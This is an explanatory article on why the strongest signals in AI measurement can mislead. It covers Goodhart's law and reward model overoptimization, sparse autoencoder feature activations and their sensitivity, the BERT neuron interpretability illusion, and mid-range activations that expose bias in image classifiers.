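# When a Stronger Signal Does Not Mean a Clearer Meaning: Activations, Steering, Rewards and Confidence

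## What a strong signal is, and why strength can mislead

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of its practical work relies on numbers. A model computes some of these internally, and others are scores that a second model gives to its answers. Researchers commonly treat the size, or magnitude, of such a number as a measure of relevance. They expect a higher value to mean more of whatever the number measures, and the highest values to be the clearest cases.

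Four common practices depend on that assumption.

- Researchers decide what a part of a neural network represents by reading the inputs that activate it most.
- To get more of a behavior from a model, they add a larger multiple of the direction that goes with it to the model's internal state.
- Developers train models toward responses with higher reward, and treat a wide gap in reward between two responses as a firmer preference than a narrow one.
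- Operators of a classifier act first, or only, on its most confident outputs.

All four are sensible and often work within the range of ordinary data. They go wrong when a high value is an artifact, meaning something other than the property of interest produced it.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. Its activations are the internal numbers in that computation. At any one layer, they form a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, one for each neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite these vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned direction is a feature, and the feature's activation is the amount of that direction in the sum. The top activating examples of a neuron or feature are the inputs in a dataset that produce its highest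 values. In steering, a researcher multiplies a direction by a coefficient, the steering strength, and adds the result to the activations while the model runs.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI has marked the better one. The difference between the two scores in a pair is the reward margin. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score well. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality that developers want, and checking it requires a better measure, called the gold reward. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of the original model, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Picking the best of n responses can also move the distribution, without any training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model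 Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the resulting divergence, which is about 6 for n = 1,000.

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it chooses. A probe is a small classifier whose input is another model's activations. An input is out-of-distribution for a model if it is unlike the model's training data.

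### Observed, selected and imposed values

A feature activation of 40 can be very different evidence depending on how it was obtained. It might have turned up on a sentence in a page of ordinary text, or it might be the highest value from a scan of ten million sentences. Or someone might have set the activation to 40 by hand while the model was processing a sentence that would have produced 2.

An observed value is one that occurs on data nobody chose for its score. To test whether higher values are stronger evidence of a property, researchers can sample inputs from every level of the score, including low ones, and have people judge whether each input has the property. If the share that has it rises with the score, higher values are stronger evidence within the sampled range. Examining only the top-scoring inputs can't show this, because twenty similar examples at the top give no information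 about the middle. Even a good result doesn't extend to values above the highest one sampled.

Selecting the highest of many values favors those with positive errors as well as those with high true values. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows this for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and takes the best. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. For example, if three options are all worth exactly zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it averages about 2.

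The remedy is to measure the winner again with something that played no part in choosing it. Geneticists, who search very many DNA variants for links to a trait, know the problem as the winner's curse. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* (2025) describes a correction that repeatedly splits the sample, using one part to find the associated variants and the other to estimate how strong their effects are. Running the same reward model again on the same response would not correct an AI score, because in ordinary use the model returns the same score each time and so repeats any error. The retest has to come from a different scorer or from people. Training against a score is a more powerful form of selection, because it changes which responses the model produces and can move them outside the distribution on which the reward model was trained.

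Values that researchers impose on a network raise another difficulty, because no input produced them. In activation patching, for example, researchers overwrite part of a network's internal state and observe the effect on the output. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that some patching experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15, and that researchers often don't test whether the network could reach the resulting state naturally. Even modest edits can push a state outside the natural range. Their simplest proof represents the natural states as a disk of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the far right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top edge gives a new state r√2 from the center, about 41% farther out than the edge, although each coordinate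 is ordinary on its own.

Claims about a model's behavior still hold when an activation leaves its natural range if the change doesn't affect any later computation. Grant and colleagues consider the change dangerous when it activates pathways the network doesn't use on natural inputs. Those pathways can produce the behavior the researcher expected, and so seem to confirm that a mechanism causes it, even though the mechanism doesn't do so in normal operation.

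So the test for an imposed value starts by checking whether the altered activations still resemble natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a check on Gemma 3, comparing the length and direction of altered and unaltered activations against natural variation across 3,000 trials. The length ratios stayed between 0.91 and 1.10, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was always above 0.99, a slightly looser bound than the natural range of 0.997 to 1.000. Stronger evidence comes from edits at other positions in the text, which caused comparable drift without the same effect on the output, so general disruption is a poor explanation for that effect.

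Setting a number directly also breaks its link to its usual causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who changes test scores, which raises them without anyone learning anything. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper classifies such failures as causal Goodhart, separately from failures that selection alone can produce.

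### A score as meaning plus error

For observed and selected values a small model captures most of what can happen. Write the score as

U = V + X

where U is the number on the screen, V is the meaning, the amount of the property really present in the units of the score, and X is the error. The notation is that of Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, who use it for reward models, with V as true utility. It fits a feature's activation equally well. For a classifier, whose confidence cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, the log-odds make a better U.

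Let V and X be independent and normal, each with mean zero. The expected meaning at a given score u is then

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the meaning V has variance 1 and the error has standard deviation 0.5, and so variance 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The expected V is then 1.6 for a score of 2 and 4 for a score of 5. If the error varied as much as V, the fraction would be one half. Because the fraction lies between 0 and 1, a higher score always raises the expected V, but by less than the increase in the score. Anyone who has to choose one candidate should therefore still choose the one with the highest score.

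Selecting on a proxy selects for the goal and also for the gap between the two. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Gregory Lewis's essay *Why the tails come apart* (2014) gave the pattern its other common name and uses baseball pitches as one example. A pitch's speed as it leaves the hand correlates strongly with its speed over the plate, but the fastest pitches at one point are not the fastest at the other. A plot of two correlated quantities forms an ellipse, which has no corner where both reach their maximum.

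The upward slope doesn't depend on V being normal. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (2023) describes Tweedie's formula, which recovers the expected meaning from the distribution of observed scores alone. For normal error with variance s², it is

E[V | U = u] = u + s² × (d/du) log p(u),

where p is the density of the scores. In the example above the second term equals −0.2u, which gives 0.8u again. The slope of the whole expression works out to the variance of V among cases with score u, divided by s², and a variance is never negative. So whatever the distribution of V, the ranking by expected meaning stays correct as long as the error is normal, independent of V and equally large for every case. Gao and colleagues draw the corresponding inference for the case where V is normal too: if quality falls while the score is still rising, either the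 error has some other distribution or another kind of failure is at work.

### One bad case in a thousand

Now the error's standard deviation varies between cases. V is still normal with variance 1, and the error's standard deviation is still 0.5 in 999 cases out of 1,000, but in the remaining case it is 10. That case might be a corrupted input or a text unlike anything in the training data. The observer sees only U and has nothing else to identify that case.

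| Score U | Probability of an artifact | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 68% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.09 |

Up to a score of about 4, the rare cases hardly matter. Above that, the expected level of the property falls so sharply that a score of 6 is weaker evidence of the property than a score of 1.

The row for U = 5 comes from Bayes' rule. In an ordinary case U has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so a score of 5 lies about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, where the normal density is 0.0000162. In an artifact case U has variance 1 + 100 = 101. The same score is then only half a standard deviation out, and the density is 0.0351. Weight each density by how common its kind of case is:

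- ordinary: 0.999 × 0.0000162 = 0.0000162
- artifact: 0.001 × 0.0351 = 0.0000351

The probability of an artifact is 0.0000351 / (0.0000351 + 0.0000162), or 68%. If the case is ordinary, the expected V is 0.8 × 5 = 4. If it is an artifact, the expected V is 5/101, about 0.05, because nearly all of the score is error. The overall expected V is 0.32 × 4 + 0.68 × 0.05, or about 1.3.

The switch is abrupt because the ordinary density falls much faster than the artifact density. Between U = 4 and U = 5, the ordinary density falls by a factor of 37 and the artifact density by about 4%. Artifacts make up a larger share of cases at high scores because ordinary cases become rare, even though artifacts also become slightly less common.

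When someone acts on every score above a threshold, the problem appears at lower scores than the table suggests. Artifacts make up 6% of cases with a score of exactly 4, but about two thirds of all cases with a score of 4 or more. An operator who raised the threshold from 2 to 4 to be safe would get worse cases, with the average V falling from 1.9 to 1.2.

Searching through more candidates has a similar effect. The best-scoring of 100 candidates is an artifact about 4% of the time, and its expected V is 2.2. With 1,000 candidates, the chance of an artifact rises to 30% and expected V is 2.1. With 10,000, the chance is 96% and expected V falls to 0.3, so the largest search loses most of the value the smaller ones found. A spot check of 100 random cases would probably have included no artifacts.

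Manheim and Garrabrant call this second pattern extremal Goodhart. Situations in which the proxy is extreme may differ from the ordinary ones in which people observed its relation to the goal. They describe two ways this can happen. One is that a rule was fitted on a limited range, such as a straight line through data that curves noticeably only further out. The other is a change of regime, where a different process generates the values beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge past its design tolerance may read systematically low, which changes the relation between its readings and storm damage. The mixture above is closest to a change of regime, but the boundary is blurry because its error is still independent noise added to V, as in their setup for regressional Goodhart.

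A fixed discount can correct regressional error. Multiplying every score by 0.8 makes the estimates right and leaves their order unchanged. A fixed discount can't correct the scores in the table above, because their order is wrong. Correcting the order requires information about which process produced each score, which could come from a second measure or a check on whether the input resembles the training data.

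How bad the highest-scoring items can be depends on the tail of the error, the rate at which extreme errors become rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, and Kwa and colleagues prove that sufficiently heavy-tailed error can cancel all the benefit of selection. The error in the worked example is not heavy-tailed, because both of its parts are normal. The expected V eventually rises again, by 1/101 per unit of score, and returns to 3 at a score of about 300. That score is thirty standard deviations out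 even for an artifact, so the recovery has no practical value.

All of these calculations assume that the error is independent of the meaning, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. In their example, the meaning is a standard normal value V, and the score is V plus an error. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The score is unbiased at every level of V, and neither V nor the error has a heavy tail. Yet a score of 8 almost certainly comes from a V between −1 and 1, because that requires an error of about four standard deviations, while a score of 8 without error requires a V eight standard deviations from the mean. The meaning behind such a score is therefore almost certainly at most 1, and a higher score would not raise that limit.

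## Sparse autoencoder features, whose strong activations are usually the clearest

Researchers have sampled SAE features at every level of activation, and the results mostly support the usual assumption that stronger activations have clearer meanings. Text that strongly activates a feature usually fits the feature's description. Weak activations are less reliable but still carry information.

### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

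The cleanest measurement is in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The team, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons in the part they examined. Its neurons were hard to interpret. One responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAE that the team studied most closely had 4,096 features, one of which responded to Arabic script.

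A program can recognize Arabic script, so the team could score a very large number of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose with activation strength, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Even a weak activation was evidence of Arabic script, since 25% is about 190 times the base rate, but three out of four tokens with weak activations were something else.

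Some apparent errors at low activations can be errors in the check itself. Another feature responded to DNA sequences, so the program checked it by looking for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the program and the feature often disagreed, but in all but two of the disagreements that the team displayed, the feature had correctly responded to DNA that the program missed because of details such as the space in "TGG AGT".

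Bricken and colleagues chose these features because a program could check them. For a broader sample, one of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The team divided each one's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals, and the rater judged examples from each interval against a single hypothesis for the whole range. They tested the whole range because many neurons that respond to unrelated things look consistent in their top activating examples, and the mixture shows only at lower activations. Across 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Among the features, examples from stronger intervals fit the hypothesis better than those from weaker ones.

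*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. No simple program can decide whether a text is about neuroscience or tourist attractions, so the team had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features on how well the text fitted the feature's description. The texts with strong activations all fitted well, and the fit worsened as activations weakened. For one feature, the strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and nearby attractions. The team had picked four features with straightforward meanings, so the results show what good features look like and can't be taken as an average.

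The pattern is also common in text classification models, according to *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). One feature's highest activations concern nuclear weapons, while its lower ones concern international conflict more broadly. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle. It responds more weakly to "shuttle" in contexts unrelated to space, and to "enterprise" when it refers to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise rather than the shuttle of that name.

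### Why weak activations are less clear

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations, which differ on whether a weak activation is a mistake. In two of them, weak activations carry meaning. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. Or it may track how central an example is to the concept, so that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds a little to other San Francisco landmarks because they are related to the bridge.

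Under the other explanations, these weak activations are errors. The SAE may have failed to separate two concepts, or directions that are not quite perpendicular may interfere with each other inside the model. The description might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. Bricken and colleagues add that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the one researchers want.

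A small calculation shows why such an angle would still leave strong activations clear. Suppose the learned direction is 0.95 parts "bridge" and 0.31 parts "harbor", where the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1. The learned direction is then about 18 degrees away from a pure bridge direction. Ignoring the constant offsets in an SAE, a text with 10 units of bridge and no harbor gives an activation of 9.5, and a text with 10 units of harbor and no bridge gives 3.1. If no text contains more than 10 units of harbor, any activation above 3.1 must come at least partly from bridge. This depends on the interference staying small on every input, because a single text with 30 units of harbor and no bridge would reach 9.3 and land among the top activating examples.

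These explanations are compatible, and different ones may hold for different features. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific while barely worsening the SAE's reconstruction of the model's state, which suggests that the very weakest activations are mostly noise. Somewhat stronger activations are often still loosely related to the concept. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

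*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) argues that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, concentrate reliable signals of a concept in the highest activations. The paper also suggests that SAEs might show this less sharply because the training penalty that keeps most features at zero also shrinks the remaining activations. This may reduce the contrast between the strongest activations and the moderate ones.

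### Whether the largest activations matter most

Both Anthropic papers also argue that, even if weak activations are unclear, interpreting the strong ones correctly matters most because they have the largest effect on the model's output.

In the one-layer model, there is strong evidence that a feature affects the output more when it is more active. A feature's activation passes almost linearly into the logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities for the next token. Apart from a rescaling step, doubling the activation doubles the feature's contribution. Bricken and colleagues also tested this directly by setting the Arabic feature to zero. The model's predictions of Arabic text got worse at both activation levels they displayed, and the effects were larger where the feature had been more active.

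In a deep model, many more layers process the activation before it reaches the output. Bricken and colleagues write that the claim must hold for sufficiently small activations, by continuity. For larger ones, they write, it rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments, such as the abundance of linear pathways in these networks. A later layer's response could, for instance, reach its maximum at a moderate activation and stay there as the activation grows.

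A strongly active feature has little effect on a model's output if the output barely depends on it, so comparing features requires more than their activations. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. They estimated each feature's contribution to a match by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is the change in the output per unit of activation. To check the estimates, they removed features one at a time, from the highest ranked down, and recorded how fast the output fell. It fell faster when they ranked features by activation alone than when they used a random order, and faster still when they ranked them by activation times gradient.

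In CLIP, features with stronger activations tended to be clearer. Dreyer and colleagues scored 17,455 features from one version of the model for clarity, based on how similar each feature's top activating images look to one another. The correlation between clarity and activation on the 20 top images was 0.75, and most features were low on both. This comparison between features helps a researcher decide which ones to study first. It doesn't show whether the images that activate a given feature most strongly are clearer than those that activate it more weakly, because the clarity score uses only the top images.

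### Specificity and sensitivity

Most of the evidence so far concerns specificity, which here means how often the concept is present when the feature fires (statisticians would call this precision). Sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present.

A feature can have high specificity and low sensitivity. If a dataset has 1,000 passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and a feature fires on 100 passages, 98 of them about the bridge, the feature's specificity is 98% and its sensitivity is 9.8%. Someone reading its top activating examples would see a nearly perfect bridge feature and couldn't tell that it had missed the other 902 bridge passages. Sampling weaker activations doesn't help, because a list of activating examples contains only inputs on which the feature fired.

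The Arabic script feature had such gaps. In a set of random examples, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", but another Arabic script feature was active on all five. Some gaps are therefore filled by other features, and a group of features may cover a concept that none of them covers alone. SAE training can also create gaps because it rewards solutions with few active features. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on an algebra problem because a narrower algebra feature is already active, a failure researchers call absorption.

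Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept, and because a feature may represent something narrower than its description. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every version they showed, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

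Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to test thousands of features without needing descriptions of them. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, ten of which were its top activating examples. A language model then wrote ten new passages with the same properties, and they measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

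Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with very high scores on an automated interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 (about 2%) that fired on at most a fifth.

Most of the new passages that failed to activate a feature did so because of the feature, not because they were poor imitations of its real examples. Annotators compared passages with the real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

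Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These averages cover only features that are fairly common and still fire on short excerpts. In the million-feature SAE that Tian and colleagues examined first, about four fifths of the sampled features didn't meet those conditions. They recorded only whether a feature fired, so their results can't show whether features with stronger activations are more sensitive.

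*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features active and set the rest to zero. A feature can drop out when a sentence is reworded because other features score slightly higher, even if its own score barely changes. The paper therefore tracks how far each active feature's score is above the cutoff. It warns that a brittle feature may look coherent on its top examples and still fail on a paraphrase. Some failures are legitimate, though, because certain rare features may encode a particular wording that a paraphrase removes.

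Sensitivity matters most when someone wants to draw a conclusion from a feature not firing. A request is probably harmful if it strongly activates a feature for harmful requests. But an activation of zero is good evidence that a request is harmless only if the feature fires on nearly all harmful requests.

### Descriptions written from the top examples

With millions of features, people mostly rely on short descriptions that a language model writes after seeing some activating examples. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of examples affects these descriptions. They had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, describe more than 500 features using top activating examples, random activating examples, or examples spread across activation deciles. Each decile contains a tenth of the feature's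 nonzero activations, ordered by strength.

They then treated each description as a classifier. A scoring model received the description and a mixture of contexts, and had to pick out those that activate the feature. Each feature had 100 activating contexts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. A description's specificity is how well it rules out contexts where the feature is inactive, and its sensitivity is how many of the activating contexts it covers.

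Descriptions written from top examples were more concise and better at ruling out non-activating contexts, but they missed more of the activating ones, and their accuracy fell faster toward the lower deciles. The differences were small. Median accuracy on this task was 0.74 for descriptions from all deciles and 0.72 for those from top examples, while a random description scored 0.51. On a related test, in which the scorer judges whether the right words are highlighted, the medians were 0.77 and 0.73. Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring the top-example descriptions only on the strongest examples, where they work best, would have hidden the weakness.

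Individual features varied widely around these averages. One feature seemed, from its top examples, to represent buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, as in chemistry or computing. Examples from the whole range of activations showed that it also fired on "buff" and on Buffy, the television character, and including these in the description raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample made the description worse. The top examples clearly concerned food and leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89. Given random examples, the describing model missed this theme and produced a vague account of prepositions, articles and words for quantity, which scored 0.54.

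The buffer feature seems to respond partly to a string of letters. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found clearer cases of this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They tested public SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their first example supports the usual assumption, because a feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" became more active as sentences became more closely related to coffee, across four levels of relatedness. However, it missed coffee terms such as "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema".

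Other features didn't match their descriptions. One, labeled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff". A feature supposedly about drinks, especially wine and coffee, fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself. Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. A high activation of the "coff" feature is still good evidence of the letters "coff", and misleads only a reader who trusts the label. Ronge and colleagues say that their examples are not representative, so the examples show that such features exist, but not how common they are.

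Even when a feature's description is bad, its weak activations might make sense to someone who looks at the examples directly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this with a small language model. A person sees five short texts, four of which activate the same feature at about the same strength, and has to find the one that doesn't activate it. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features and were right 65% of the time overall, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the highest deciles of activation strength. Accuracy was lower for the lower deciles, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% even there, so the weak activations of these features are far from random.

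In a second version, all five texts activated the feature, and the odd one out came from a different activation decile. Llama 3.1 70B found a text from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time, but in the reverse case it succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing. These results don't fit a feature that simply marks a concept as present or absent, because accuracy would then stay near 20%. They also don't fit a feature whose strength is a clean scale of degree, because the two cases should then be equally easy.

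One possible reason is that strong examples share a narrow theme, so a weak one stands out among them, while weak examples vary so much that a strong one looks like the most typical of them. That would fit the nuclear weapons feature, whose strong examples would not look out of place among texts about international conflict. Paulo and Belrose conclude only that most of these features can't both have a single meaning and be simply on or off.

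### How to sample examples across the range

The results suggest showing the model that writes the descriptions both the strongest examples and a range of weaker ones. The strongest examples make a narrow theme visible, as with food, and the weaker ones reveal what that theme leaves out, as with Buffy. If the two sets produce different descriptions, both are worth keeping until a test on new examples shows which is better.

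The two common ways to spread the sample give quite different pictures. Bricken and colleagues used intervals of equal width, while Paulo and colleagues used deciles, which contain equal numbers of activations. Suppose a feature's nonzero activations fall off exponentially, with an average of 1 and a highest value of about 10. The top decile then starts at 2.3, and only 7% of its members exceed 5, so ten random examples from it have about a 50% chance of including none above 5. With ten intervals of equal width, half of the examples come from above 5, but only a tenth come from the lowest interval, which contains 63% of all activations.

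Deciles are therefore better for finding out what a typical activation means, and equal intervals for finding out how the meaning changes with strength. To get the feature's overall specificity from equal intervals, a researcher has to weight each interval by its share of the activations. Weighting by activation strength as well shows how much of the feature's total activity comes from the concept. If large activations matter most, this is a better guide to the feature's influence on the output.

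Some features activate strongly on the first token of a text whatever the text is about, so it makes sense to examine that position separately. It also helps to use more than one dataset, because a feature's strongest examples can change with the data.

The choice of non-activating examples matters too. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of a dataset, so random texts without the feature are usually about something else, and even a loose description will rule them out. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder counterexamples from texts that activate a similar feature. For the drinks feature, a useful set would include "coffee" with and without "cup of", and "cup of" followed by something nobody drinks. New passages written in the style of the activating examples can test sensitivity. The examples used for scoring should be different from those used to write the description. Each level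 of activation should also get its own score, because a description can have a good average score and still fail on all the weak activations.

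## A BERT neuron whose strongest examples change with the dataset

Work on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, provided an early argument for reading examples from more than one dataset. BERT's final layer represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, one for each neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons with recognizable meanings by reading the examples that activated each neuron most strongly.

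The strongest examples for neuron 221 changed with the dataset, even though the model stayed the same. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about what a song means, such as one by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash. Among Wikipedia passages, they described dated events, including an air battle in 1940 and a football club's talks about a new stadium. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Any one of these lists would have looked like convincing evidence of what the neuron responds to.

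### The annotation experiment

To find out how common this was, the team ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from novels. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences, all from one corpus, and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. Each set contained either a neuron's top activating examples, the sentences furthest along a random direction (a mixture of all the neurons with randomly drawn weights), or random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus they were reading but not whether the sentences were random or top-scoring.

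| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. They probably imagined some of them, since at least one of the two annotators found a pattern in more than half of the random sets. The annotator who reported the most patterns per set reported almost three times as many as the one who reported the fewest. But imagined patterns can't explain the gap between 80% and 14%, so the top examples did tend to resemble one another.

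### Why each corpus gives its own answer

A neuron's activation measures how far a sentence lies along one direction in the 768-dimensional space. BERT places similar sentences near each other, and the four corpora occupy largely separate regions. Bolukbasi and colleagues confirmed this by training a simple linear classifier, which usually identified a sentence's corpus from its vector alone.

A two-dimensional example shows how this produces the illusion. Suppose the Quora questions fill a disk of radius 3 centered at (0, 5), the sentences from novels fill a disk of the same size centered at (0, −5), and the neuron's activation is the horizontal coordinate. The highest activation in each corpus is 3, at (3, 5) for Quora and (3, −5) for the novels. Those points are 10 units apart, so the sentences there may have nothing in common. But each point has close neighbors with similar content and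 nearly the same activation, so both top-ten lists look coherent.

Merging the two corpora wouldn't settle what the neuron means. If the novels' disk were one unit further to the right, the highest activation in it would be 4, and the top ten examples in the merged corpus could all come from novels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbors in the whole space. If a pattern comes from a local cluster, the two sets of distances should be similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The overlap was higher for directions with a pattern, as predicted, and the difference is statistically clear, but both numbers are so low that it is hard to conclude that clusters account for most of the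 patterns.

The illusion persisted when the team left out the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences, so it does not seem to be caused by a few odd sentences dominating every list. With all sentences included, the most distant 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

BERT's activations did have some meaning that held across corpora over their whole range, but it was not the meaning that the top ten sentences suggested. The team sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, compared with about one in 13 million expected by chance if the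 corpora were independent. Most of the words involved were common ones such as "can" and "is".

### What the random directions imply

The top examples of a random direction shared a pattern as often as those of a neuron. A pattern in a neuron's top ten examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron represents that concept, since there is no reason to think the model uses the random directions. The experiment was small and could have missed a true difference of ten or even twenty percentage points. It also does not rule out that BERT's neurons have meanings that a better test would find.

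SAE features do better than neurons on automated interpretability tests, according to *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs. Random baselines also do surprisingly well on such tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with one component fixed at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This comparison is less extreme than the one with BERT because the rest of each SAE could still learn.

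Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead. In many settings, SAEs trained on a model with random parameters, which had learned nothing about language, had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real model. The *SAEBench* tests also showed only a slight difference in interpretability, but the trained model did far better on sparse probing, which checks whether a few features can pick out a known concept. However, sparse probing barely separated Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, which scored 0.69, from the fully trained ones, which scored 0.72. A good interpretability score is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned unless it is compared with a random baseline.

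### A bias that showed only in the middle of the range

We can test an interpretation of the top examples on a second corpus, or on examples with lower values from the same dataset, as with the samples from activation deciles for SAE features. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) took the second approach with image classifiers in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, examining the logit for a class.

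They first trained a small network to name white shapes on a black background. In the training images, squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could use position as a shortcut. The six images with the highest logit for "square" were all large squares, and nothing about them suggested that position mattered. But of six random images with a logit near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, and some of the rest showed squares elsewhere. Position had apparently raised the score of the other shapes and lowered the score of the squares.

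This is probably because size affected the score more than position did, so size determined which images scored highest. Near zero, the evidence from the shape is weak or conflicts with the position, and a smaller influence becomes visible. Six images at each level are only an illustration, though.

Better evidence comes from using mid-range images to repair a classifier. In one test, O'Mahony and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1% of the training images showed blond men, and the classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 47.8%. The researchers took images with logits near zero, removed those with doubtful labels and sorted the rest into three clusters. One contained hair between blond and brown, and another contained unusual or badly lit pictures. The third was mostly blond people with short hair or other features associated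 with men, which exposed the classifier's reliance on those features. After the team retrained the final layer on a balanced selection from these clusters, worst-group accuracy rose to 85.5%. On a second task, telling land birds from water birds against misleading backgrounds, it rose from 68.4% to 87.8%.

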